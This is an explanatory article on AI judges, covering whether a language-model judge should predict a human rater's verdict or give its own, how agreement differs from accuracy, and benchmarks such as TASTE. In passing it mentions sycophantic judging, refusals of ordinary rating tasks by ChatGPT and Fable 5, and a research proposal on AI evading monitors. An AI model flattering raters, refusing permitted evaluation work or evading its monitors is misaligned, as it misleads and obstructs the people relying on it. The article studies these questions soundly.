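# AI judges: predicting the human verdict or giving their own

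## The two questions an AI judge can be asked

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or approves outputs in place of a human evaluator. The outputs, such as answers to users' questions, summaries, code or finished office work, usually come from another language model. A developer gives the judge the task, the output and some instructions, and the judge returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. That verdict can be a prediction of what a particular person would decide or the model's own assessment. The two are easy to confuse because they often agree.

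The practice took hold in 2023. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) gave models the same instructions and questions that human raters had received. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". According to *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023), Microsoft's search engine Bing had already been using language models alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline quality measurements since late 2022.

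Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low cost. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, human experts took 109 minutes on average to assess one model's deliverable, at a cost of about $86 per assessment. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a thousand AI verdicts on pairs of answers cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of using crowd workers.

Benchmarks are the most visible use. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, an AI grader marks each criterion as passed or failed. Its verdict matched the human verdict on 96.2% of items (its agreement), while a second human agreed with the human label 99.8% of the time (the human ceiling). The automated grader in *GDPval* makes a looser decision, whether a model's deliverable or a professional's is preferable, and both figures are far lower, with 65.7% agreement and a ceiling of 70.8%.

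AI judges also supply training rewards. Developers commonly fit a reward model to human comparisons so that it outputs scores, then use those scores to train another model. Dubois and colleagues used AI judges instead of people to make the comparisons. Finally, a judge can approve outputs while a system is running. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) concerns a judge that approves or rejects the output at each step of a task.

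### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In single-item, or "pointwise", judging, the judge receives one answer and returns a score or a pass/fail decision. In pairwise judging, it receives two answers to the same question and picks one or declares a tie. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds a listwise form for longer lists of candidates, but most research concerns single items and pairs.

Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and scoring them one at a time. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems under test, so comparing every pair soon takes many judgments. Single scores take fewer, but they can miss a small difference between two answers, and they tend to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pairwise judging mainly to collecting preferences, and single-item judging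 to work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading a student's solution against a rubric (the written criteria given to human or AI evaluators). In either format, the developer can give the judge a reference answer to check against.

The question's format doesn't determine whose verdict the judge should give. "What score would this reviewer give?" and "How good is this answer?" are both single-item questions, but the first calls for the reviewer's verdict and the second for the judge's own.

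### One item, two questions

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. Answer A explains in three plain sentences that air pressure falls with height, that water therefore boils at a lower temperature (about 93 °C at 2,000 metres), and that the pasta cooks more slowly as a result. Answer B begins with a remark about holidays in the Alps and breaks off in mid-sentence. A human reviewer will choose between them, and a developer wants an AI judge to do the same job. One possible prompt is:

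> The reviewer is a keen home cook with no training in physics. Which of the two answers below would this reviewer prefer? Reply A or B.

This is a prediction question: an instruction to say what a named person or group would decide. The alternative is shorter:

> Which of the two answers below is better? Reply A or B.

This is an own-judgment question, which asks what the model itself finds better, correct or acceptable. For this pair, the reply should be A under both prompts, because the reviewer can easily see the fault in answer B without knowing any physics.

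In a second version of the example, answer B is more attractive. It gives the same correct explanation at greater length, in a friendly tone and with a list of cooking tips, but adds that a spoonful of salt will bring the boiling point back up to 100 °C. This is false, since a spoonful in a pot of water raises the boiling point by only a fraction of a degree. The reviewer misses the error, likes the tips and picks B. That choice is the human verdict, so the correct reply to the prediction question is B. The correct reply to the own-judgment question is A, at least if a false claim counts for more than some useful tips.

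A judge that knows about the salt can answer B to the prediction question and A to the own-judgment question without contradicting itself. If it predicts A, it has wrongly assumed that the reviewer knows about the salt too. If it gives B as its own judgment because the reviewer would like B, it is being sycophantic, which means shifting a verdict toward what someone wants to hear and away from what the evidence supports.

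The reviewer in this example is plausible. In data collected by Dubois and colleagues, human annotators preferred the longer of two outputs 62% of the time and favoured outputs with lists 69% of the time. A longer answer may deserve to win, but if length itself sways the verdict, that is an evaluator bias, a systematic shift caused by something that should not matter, such as order, length or authorship. To forecast a person's verdict well, an AI judge has to reproduce the same biases it would have to avoid when judging quality itself.

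The two questions also call for different information. To answer the prediction question, the judge must know something about the reviewer, and descriptions of people often leave out what it needs. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave models a profile of a real person, asked which of two responses that person would prefer, and compared the reply with the person's own choice. The best model, GPT-4, averaged 72.5% agreement (which the paper calls accuracy) across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Its agreement was 94.6% on a dataset in which the profile practically revealed the choice, but only 63.5% on opinion-survey questions and 59.1% on reactions to distressing news stories.

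Dong and colleagues attribute the weak results largely to the profiles, since knowing that someone is a doctor reveals little about which drinks that person likes. Their comparison with crowd workers supports this. Crowd workers who saw the same profiles did about as well as GPT-4 on 300 survey items, matching the person's choice 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

The answer to "Which story would a human prefer?" also depends on which human is meant. Chiang and Lee cite earlier research in which crowd workers could not distinguish stories by GPT-2, an early language model, from stories by people, while English teachers clearly preferred the human ones.

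### Prompts that fall between the two

Few published prompts are as clear as the pair above. The prompt by Zheng and colleagues comes close to asking only for the model's own judgment. They tell the model to act as "an impartial judge", list qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and end by asking it to be as objective as possible. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reuses the prompt almost word for word.

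The prompt of AlpacaEval, a widely used leaderboard for chat models, mixes the two questions. *ReIFE* (2024) reprints its opening, which calls for the best output "from a human perspective" and a ranking of "the most accurate and human-preferred answers". *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a fuller version, whose final instruction is to evaluate the models on the "quality and relevance" of their outputs, without mentioning humans. For the pasta question, "most accurate" points to answer A and "human-preferred" to answer B, and the prompt contains no rule for choosing between them.

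Other prompts assign a role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers templates for single items and for pairs, and both begin by telling the model that it is "an expert evaluator". One template in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) opens with "Imagine you are a human annotator now." This could mean that the model should reproduce the annotator's verdict, oversights included, or that it should do the annotator's job as well as it can. Chiang and Lee ran into a related difficulty when they gave ChatGPT a question written for people, which asked how enjoyable "you" find a story. ChatGPT sometimes declined, saying that an AI cannot experience enjoyment, and they regenerated the response until it gave a rating.

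In two early tests, giving the judge the role of a human rater lowered its agreement with human verdicts, the opposite of what one might expect if a role worked like a prediction question. Thomas and colleagues tried 32 prompt variants for judging whether a web page suits a search, half of them with the line "you are a search quality rater". The line lowered Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, by 0.04 on average, and an instruction to simulate five separate raters lowered it by 0.13. Gao and colleagues told ChatGPT that it was a human annotator, and the correlation of its coherence scores with human scores on individual summaries fell from 0.56 to 0.47. Neither result should carry much weight, because the models are old and, in the search experiment, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across paraphrases of a single prompt.

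A third habit is to give the model the instructions or rubric written for the human judges. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, did this wherever they could across 20 datasets of human annotations. This changes the question, even though it seems the fairest way to put a model in a person's place. Dubois and colleagues, for example, told their crowd workers to decide by their own judgment and "your own preference". A person who follows that instruction gives a human verdict, but a model given the same instruction is being asked for its own verdict, even if the researcher hopes to get the human's.

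It is also uncertain whether the model applies the rubric at all. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) suggested that judges might instead give higher scores to text that resembles their training data, and tested this by varying the amount of instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores was 0.414 when the prompt only asked for a quality score, 0.468 when it named a criterion such as coherence, and 0.469 when it also explained what each score meant. Murugadoss and colleagues interpret the negligible gain from the detailed rubric as a sign that GPT-4 already understood the criterion much as the annotators did, but the results would look the same if it had ignored the details.

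Recent models can give very different marks from human graders even with nearly the same rubric. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares AI graders with teaching assistants on 56 student projects, over 22 shared rubric items worth 100 points. On average, GPT-6 Sol marked 48 points lower than the assistants and Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the AI graders had a slightly modified rubric and no report from running the students' code. Opus 5.5 still followed the assistants' ordering of the projects better than any other grader, with a correlation of 0.74, while Haiku 4.5, which marked only 6 points lower on average, followed it worst, at 0.46. A uniformly harsh grader would still pick the project the assistants preferred in most pairs, but its scores would need correcting before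 they could predict the marks students receive.

### Wording, scoring label and training signal

Like the wording of the question, the scoring label can point a set-up toward the human verdict or away from it. The label is the answer against which a researcher marks the judge's verdict. Suppose a judge answers "Which is better?" with A in the pasta case. The judge is wrong if the label is the reviewer's choice, but right if the label comes from a chemist who checked the claim about salt. Scoring against the chemist's kind of label measures accuracy, which is the share of items on which a verdict matches the correct answer, where one exists.

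Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 against both kinds of label, human votes and correct answers. On open-ended questions, its verdicts agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. GPT-4 also judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. The prompts told it to act as an "impartial judge" throughout. Its high agreement with human votes was therefore no guide to how well it would recognize wrong answers.

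Human labels are the more common choice, and *Fairness or Fluency?* notes that researchers often measure pairwise judges by their correlation with human preference. Much of the field thus asks the model for its own judgment but scores the answer as a prediction of the human one. This makes disagreement hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues point out that if a machine's labels match human labels 80% of the time, the other 20% may be the fault of the machine, the humans, or both. Agreement is also ambiguous, and Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may match simply because similar biases affect them.

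Bing responded by taking its reference labels largely from the searchers themselves, who knew what they were looking for. Thomas and colleagues measured every other labeller against those labels. Compared with typical crowd workers, Microsoft employees scored 24% better and GPT-4 scored 28% better. Labels that record one person's judgment can therefore expose the mistakes of other people who were guessing what that person needed.

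The training signal is the feedback used to train the judge. Developers can reward the model for matching people's choices, which trains it to agree with people, or for matching a checked result, such as the solution to an equation, which trains it to be correct whatever people would choose. General-purpose chat models have usually been trained extensively on human preferences, and Zheng and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect them to be good substitutes for human raters. This training also means that such a model's "own" judgment is not independent of human approval.

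Training can override the wording of the prompt. Suppose a developer trains a judge on thousands of verdicts from reviewers like the home cook, always with the prompt "Which is better?". Each time the reviewers miss an error in an attractive answer and choose it, training rewards the judge for choosing it too. The judge will learn to reply B as a prediction of the reviewer's verdict, even though the prompt never mentions a reviewer.

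## What agreement with humans measures

AI judges are usually scored by their agreement with humans. This favors a judge that predicts the human verdict well over one that makes good judgments of its own, because matching a mistaken human counts as a success.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a judge and a human each decide whether a series of solutions to equations is correct. Call the judge's accuracy *a* and the human's *h*. With only two possible verdicts, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a human mistake on an item makes a mistake by the judge neither more nor less likely. Then both are right on a share *ah* of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), which gives:

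> agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

Suppose a human is right on 75% of items, a judge is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 71.25% of items and both are wrong on 1.25%, so they agree on 72.5%. A perfect judge would agree with the human on only 75%, because it would disagree with every human mistake.

A judge that predicts the human verdict might match it 90% of the time, whether the human is right or wrong. Its answer is correct when it matches a correct human verdict (0.90 × 0.75) or differs from a wrong one (0.10 × 0.25), so its accuracy is 70%. Its agreement with humans is 17.5 points higher than the accurate judge's, but its accuracy is 25 points lower.

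How much agreement distorts the judge's accuracy depends on the human's accuracy, *h*. With *h* at 0.75, each extra point of judge accuracy adds half a point of agreement. With *h* at 0.5, agreement is 50% however accurate the judge is. If people choose a persuasive wrong answer more often than not, *h* is below 0.5 and a more accurate judge agrees with them less.

### When judge and human share errors

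The judge's errors are often not independent of the human's. Some items are hard for everyone, and models trained on human preferences may have picked up human mistakes. If the judge and the human are both wrong more often than independence predicts, by a share *c* of all items, then they are also both right more often by the same share. Agreement therefore rises by 2*c*, even though the judge's accuracy hasn't changed.

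In the example, the judge is wrong on 5% of items. Agreement rises from 72.5% to 80% if the human is also wrong on all of those items, and falls to 70% if the human is right on all of them. The table shows how 400 items would divide.

| Judge | Both right | Only judge right | Only human right | Both wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, independent errors | 285 | 95 | 15 | 5 | 95% | 72.5% |
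| Accurate, all its errors shared | 300 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 95% | 80% |
| Predicts the human | 270 | 10 | 30 | 90 | 70% | 90% |

A judge's agreement with a human can rise from 72.5% to 80% only because it now makes the human's mistakes instead of its own, and a developer may take this for improvement.

Research comparing people with image-recognition models measures this overlap with what *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calls error consistency, the agreement between two observers beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The correction matters because, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates, two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated. Error consistency is 0 for the first judge in the table, 0.27 for the second and 0.75 for the predictor. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that a large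 difference in accuracy rules out a high value, so the accurate judge cannot score above 0.27 with this human. The measure shows how alike two observers are, and a judge much better than the human will score low on it.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct a judge's measured error rates for human mistakes. The method requires that the human error rates are known and that, once the correct answer is fixed, the judge's errors are independent of the humans' errors. In the simple example above, the correction means solving the agreement formula for *a*, which gives (0.725 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.95, the judge's true accuracy. The same calculation for the predictor gives an impossible accuracy of 130%, which shows that its errors are not independent of the humans'. Choi and colleagues warn that a single human label per item is generally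 not enough to determine accuracy when the humans' reliability is unknown.

### The human ceiling

A judge's raw agreement with humans is hard to interpret without knowing how often humans agree with each other. On *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI models, the judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), where annotators decided whether a model had held its position or given in, two humans reached a kappa of only 0.395 on 30 items, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous cases, which is plausible, though 30 items is a small sample.

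A judge can exceed the ceiling. Two people who are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 62.5% of items, which is the ceiling here. The 95% accurate judge agrees with either of them on 72.5%, because it makes fewer mistakes than a second person would. The predictor also exceeds the ceiling, because it reproduces one person's mistakes.

The ceiling rises if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. They could agree on 90% of items while each was right on only 75%. The accurate judge's 72.5% agreement would look poor next to 90%. Comparing a judge with the human ceiling shows whether it disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other, but not who is right when the judge and a person disagree.

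Combining several people's labels is a partial remedy. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. The gain disappears if the same attractive falsehood misleads all three.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with a second human into a pass-or-fail test. A judge passes if it represents a group of annotators about as well as the group's own members do. The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. For yes-or-no labels or other categories, it works as follows:

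1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the left-out annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract a tolerance, ε, from the annotator's result. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's result is significantly higher than what remains. If so, the judge wins against this annotator.
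4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The winning rate, ω, is the share of annotators against whom the judge wins.
5. Pass the judge if ω is at least 0.5.

The tolerance, ε, represents the money and effort that a judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose a judge does at least as well as an expert on 75% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The judge has to beat the expert's rate minus ε. If ε is 0.2, that threshold is 65%, which the judge can beat given enough items. If ε is 0.1, the threshold is 75%, and the judge fails. A judge can therefore pass while representing the group slightly worse than the people it replaces.

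The results depended heavily on the tolerance, ε. Calderon and colleagues found that almost every model failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and almost every one passed when it was above 0.3. With the suggested values, on nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed under at least one style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the set of chat comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, where GPT-4o reached the human ceiling but still failed the test. It matched the majority vote on 68% of items, slightly more than the 66% on which two human experts agreed, but won against none of the three experts when tested on the full set without examples.

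Lopsided labels cause another problem. On one part of a summarization dataset, the majority of annotators gave the top score to 89% of summaries, so a judge that always gave the top score would pass. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rarer labels in such cases.

They also prove that the best possible judge under their test predicts the annotators' majority vote, or their average when the labels are numbers. The test therefore measures how well a judge predicts the human verdict. If three home cooks all miss the false claim about salt and choose answer B, a judge that chooses A loses that item to each of them. Calderon and colleagues use the group's view as a substitute for correct answers, which they assume are unavailable. Where correct answers exist, they suggest comparing both the judge and the people with those answers, and setting ε to zero. The winning rate is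 then the share of people the judge outperforms. A model that scores 70 on an exam beats the average of three people who score 80, 80 and 20, but it outperforms only one of them, so its winning rate is a third.

### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers from question-answering systems. Both the models and the annotators scored each answer by how well it matched a reference answer.

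Their method first correlates a model's scores with the annotators' average. The 36 models with a correlation of at least 0.80 continued to the next step. But correlation does not detect consistently harsh marking, such as the AI grading of student projects described earlier.

The second step therefore measures kappa between the model and each annotator. Han and colleagues then calculate *z*, the number of standard deviations by which the model's kappa is above or below the typical kappa between humans. They call a model "human-like" if *z* is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like, 4 were super-consistent, and 9 agreed with the annotators too little to be either.

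Newer or better-known models did not always do better. Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from 2024, came first with a kappa of 0.813, compared with 0.801 between humans. GPT-5-chat passed the first step but failed the second, with a kappa of 0.72. Its lower score doesn't prove that its verdicts were worse, because the human labels could be wrong, though the reference answers should have reduced human errors. The highest scores are also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues say that a super-consistent model may be identifying the right answer more reliably than any one person, or ignoring subtleties over which people reasonably differ, and that their benchmark cannot determine which.

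The boundary between human-like and super-consistent models is also imprecise. Han and colleagues recalculate the human baseline for each model and estimate its spread from only three pairs of annotators. As a result, GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while the smaller Bagel 34B counts as super-consistent with 0.804.

### Unstable human labels

All these methods treat a human label as a fixed target, but a person may give a different label on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such changes in two datasets: PRISM, in which people rated AI responses, and PluriHarms, in which they rated the harmfulness of requests. They paired similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms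 were inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure overestimates instability, because four of its seven pairs of requests differed in ways that should have affected the ratings. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

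PRISM also contains exact repeats. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 exact repeats and classified 25 as "non-attitudes", ratings from people who had no real preference to report. They chose these cases because the ratings differed, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such changes are.

A survey of fifteen participants adds little. They rated two pairs of reworded requests, and the average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the pairs, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. About 13% of participants (two people) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift.

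Random changes would largely cancel out over many annotators, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of requests. The remaining labels were not necessarily better, since someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

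Reviewers' inconsistency also limits how accurately any judge can predict their verdicts. Suppose a reviewer shown the same pair many times would choose B 90% of the time. The best prediction is always B, which will still be wrong 10% of the time. The reviewer's own earlier choice is a worse predictor, because it would match a later choice only 82% of the time.

### Scoring judges on correctness

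The alternative is to score a judge against correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) does this with pairs of responses to difficult questions, on the grounds that crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to factual and logical correctness on such questions. According to *GRP* (Song, Zheng and Luo, 2025), JudgeBench's main set has 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. A judge should first check whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both responses pass. For the pasta question, this order favours answer A even if a reader enjoys the cooking tips in B.

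JudgeBench was hard for the models of 2024, and its abstract describes GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing. Song and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the judge was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. A later version of GPT-4o scored 61.7%. Claude 3 Haiku scored 16%, which suggests that it often declared ties or changed its verdict when the order changed.

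Some studies combine correctness benchmarks with preference data. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on 17 datasets. Nine of the datasets contain human preferences, two contain AI preferences, and six contain labels from benchmarks such as JudgeBench. A low average across such a mixture cannot show whether a judge is poor at recognizing correct answers or at predicting what people prefer.

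Benchmark labels can also be wrong, so a strong judge can lose points for a correct verdict even on a test of correctness. For *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people reviewed 183 items from JudgeBench and two other benchmarks on which AI judges had disagreed. They could not name a single winner for 36 of the items, because both answers were acceptable, neither was, or there was no way to tell. On two of the benchmarks, the reviewers' decisions favoured GPT-6 by 1.7 and 3.3 points more than the original labels had.

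### Choosing a standard

A developer who wants to know which of two answers customers will choose needs a judge that agrees with customers. Scoring the judge on correctness would penalize it for predicting customers' mistakes, which the developer also wants to know about. If the developer will use the verdict to decide whether to approve code or reward a proof, correctness is the better standard, especially when human reviewers can't see the facts that determine the right answer. But scoring on correctness can miss other weaknesses, since a judge that reliably finds the wrong answer to a mathematics problem may still be poor at telling a clear explanation from a confusing one.

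Many questions have no verifiable answer, such as which of two home-workout plans is better. Cao and colleagues showed two such plans to 19 judges, and 8 preferred one while 11 preferred the other. Yet all 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful. This pattern was common across the 50,013 pairs they collected. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of individual qualities. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how much each quality matters.

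There is a good case for using agreement on such questions, because someone has to decide what matters most. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' comparisons of individual qualities fixed and learned from each dataset's labels how much weight to give each quality. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. This gain came from matching the priorities behind the labels more closely, not from assessing the answers' individual qualities better. Those priorities vary between datasets as well as between individuals. Longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so a judge that favors length would agree more with the first dataset's labels and less with the second's.

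A question of taste can contain questions of fact, so accuracy still matters in these cases. A reader's preference between two workout plans, for example, doesn't change whether an exercise is safe for someone with a knee injury. When judges in the same study chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

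## Changing only the prompt

The most direct way to compare the two questions is to ask the same model both about the same items and score its answers against the same human verdicts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with 19 models, which had to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Nobody can look up which proposal is better, so the labels are experienced researchers' choices. The paper's accuracy scores therefore measure agreement with those researchers.

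The comparison is a side experiment. Baig and colleagues designed the benchmark to test whether models could stand in for researchers when someone needs feedback on an idea. This limits what the comparison can show about the two questions.

### How researchers made the labels

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that could have motivated it. After some additions and removals, 45 questions remained. The same model then wrote new proposals to answer these questions, and human raters received three per question, 135 in all. One of these proposals was to test whether an AI system gets better at evading its monitors once it has seen how they behave in practice.

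Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. For each question, four of them first scored every proposal alone, from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea on the level of a full-time researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The solo scores made poor labels. Two researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% for verdicts that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Averaging two partners' solo scores gave 57%, so discussion may do more than average out noise. However, the 68% and 57% figures each rest on only about 50 comparisons.

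Fable 5, another Claude model, used transcripts of the discussions to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but it often doesn't change people's expectations and priorities. A model would need information about both to predict a particular researcher's verdict.

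Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's choice became the label. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 eligible pairs, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimated the human ceiling indirectly, because in 74 of the 92 pairs the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair. The labelled proposal scored higher 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Without the four most frequent proposals, the estimate falls to about 70%. All of these figures are far above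 53%, as one would expect after a filter that keeps only clear preferences.

### What changed between the prompts

In the prediction prompt, Baig and colleagues told the model that it was modelling one specific researcher and instructed it to "Predict {researcher}'s taste, not your own", replacing {researcher} with a code such as R1. In the own-judgment prompt, they told the model to act as an expert research mentor and began the instruction with "Using your own research taste". Under both prompts, the model wrote a paragraph of reasoning and then gave a probability that the first proposal was preferred or stronger.

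Besides wording the question differently, the prediction prompt included background on the raters: where they had trained, how they recorded their scores, and that they had discussed each question with a partner. It also included the instruction they had received to judge every proposal as if the date were 1 February 2026. That date could affect a verdict because the rubric penalizes ideas that someone has already published, and a proposal that was new in February may have looked familiar by summer.

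The own-judgment prompt left out this background, but both prompts included the rubric written for the researchers. The rubric calls for preferences that an experienced researcher in the field would agree with, and it defines the scores by what a language model, a research fellow or a mentor would typically propose. A model that follows the rubric therefore gives its own verdict using the researchers' criteria rather than its own.

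The prediction prompt gave R1's group but no information about R1's taste, which the model most needed to predict R1. The prompt described how "the assessments below" had been recorded, but in the main test no assessments followed. At best, the model could predict a typical member of the group. That is nearly the same task as in the own-judgment prompt, where a supposed expert from the same field applied the same rubric.

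A cleaner experiment would give the model identical background in both prompts and change only the final question. It would also include a condition with real information about the person. Without these controls, a difference between the two scores could come from the question, the background or the role, and the effects of two of these could cancel out.

### The results

Nine of the 19 models are Anthropic's (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), three are OpenAI's, and the other seven come from Google and five other developers. All 19 came out between October 2025 and July 2026. The table gives each model's agreement with the researchers' choices at its highest reasoning setting, ordered by the difference in agreement between the two questions.

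| Model | Prediction question | Own-judgment question | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 51% | 62% | +11 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 48% | 56% | +8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 62% | +6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 45% | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 58% | +2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Fable 5 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
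| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48% | 47% | −1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 49% | 47% | −2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 50% | −2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56% | 52% | −4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52% | 46% | −6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 48% | 41% | −7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54% | 46% | −8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 50% | −8 |

These rounded percentages average 51.8% for the prediction question and 51.9% for the own-judgment question. Nine models did better when giving their own judgment, eight when predicting, and two scored the same both ways. Baig and colleagues conclude only that the effect depends on the model.

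Even that may be too strong. Baig and colleagues estimate that each score is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, so most of the models can't be distinguished from guessing under either question. Fable 5's 60% when predicting the human verdict is only just distinguishable from chance. It also refused some of the queries, and a few of its missing answers may have been filled with Opus 4.8's. Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 are more clearly above chance when giving their own judgment, at 62%. But the table has 38 scores, and if every model were guessing, about one score would be that high by luck.

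The uncertainty in the difference between two scores on the same pairs depends on how many verdicts changed, not on the uncertainty of a single score. Suppose a new prompt leads a model to change its verdict on a quarter of the pairs, 23 of 92, and each change is as likely to lose a match with the researcher as to gain one. The difference between the two scores would then have a standard deviation of about 5 points (√23 divided by 92). Among 19 models, the largest difference would typically be about 11 points. The differences in the table have a root mean square of 5.2 points, and the largest is 11. Chance could therefore account for all of them if the prompts did change about a quarter of the verdicts, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell whether they did.

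Opus 5 is the model most likely to show a real effect, with a gain of 11 points, or about ten more matches. If it changed only ten verdicts, all for the better, chance alone would rarely produce that result. If it changed 40, gaining 25 matches and losing 15, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

The repeated proposals are another reason for caution about Opus 5's result. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, making up 40 of the 92 pairs. If a change of prompt makes a model rate one of these proposals higher, up to ten verdicts can change together, so the 92 pairs provide less information than 92 independent pairs would. About seven of Opus 5's ten extra matches came from those 40 pairs. On the other 52, it scored 56% when predicting and 62% when giving its own judgment, a difference of about three pairs.

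Removing the repeated proposals lowered most models' scores on both questions. On the 52 remaining pairs, models averaged 44% when predicting the human verdict and 46% when giving their own, both below chance. Haiku 4.5 fell from 56% to 40% on prediction and from 62% to 53% on its own judgment, which suggests that much of its earlier score came from a few lucky opinions about the repeated proposals.

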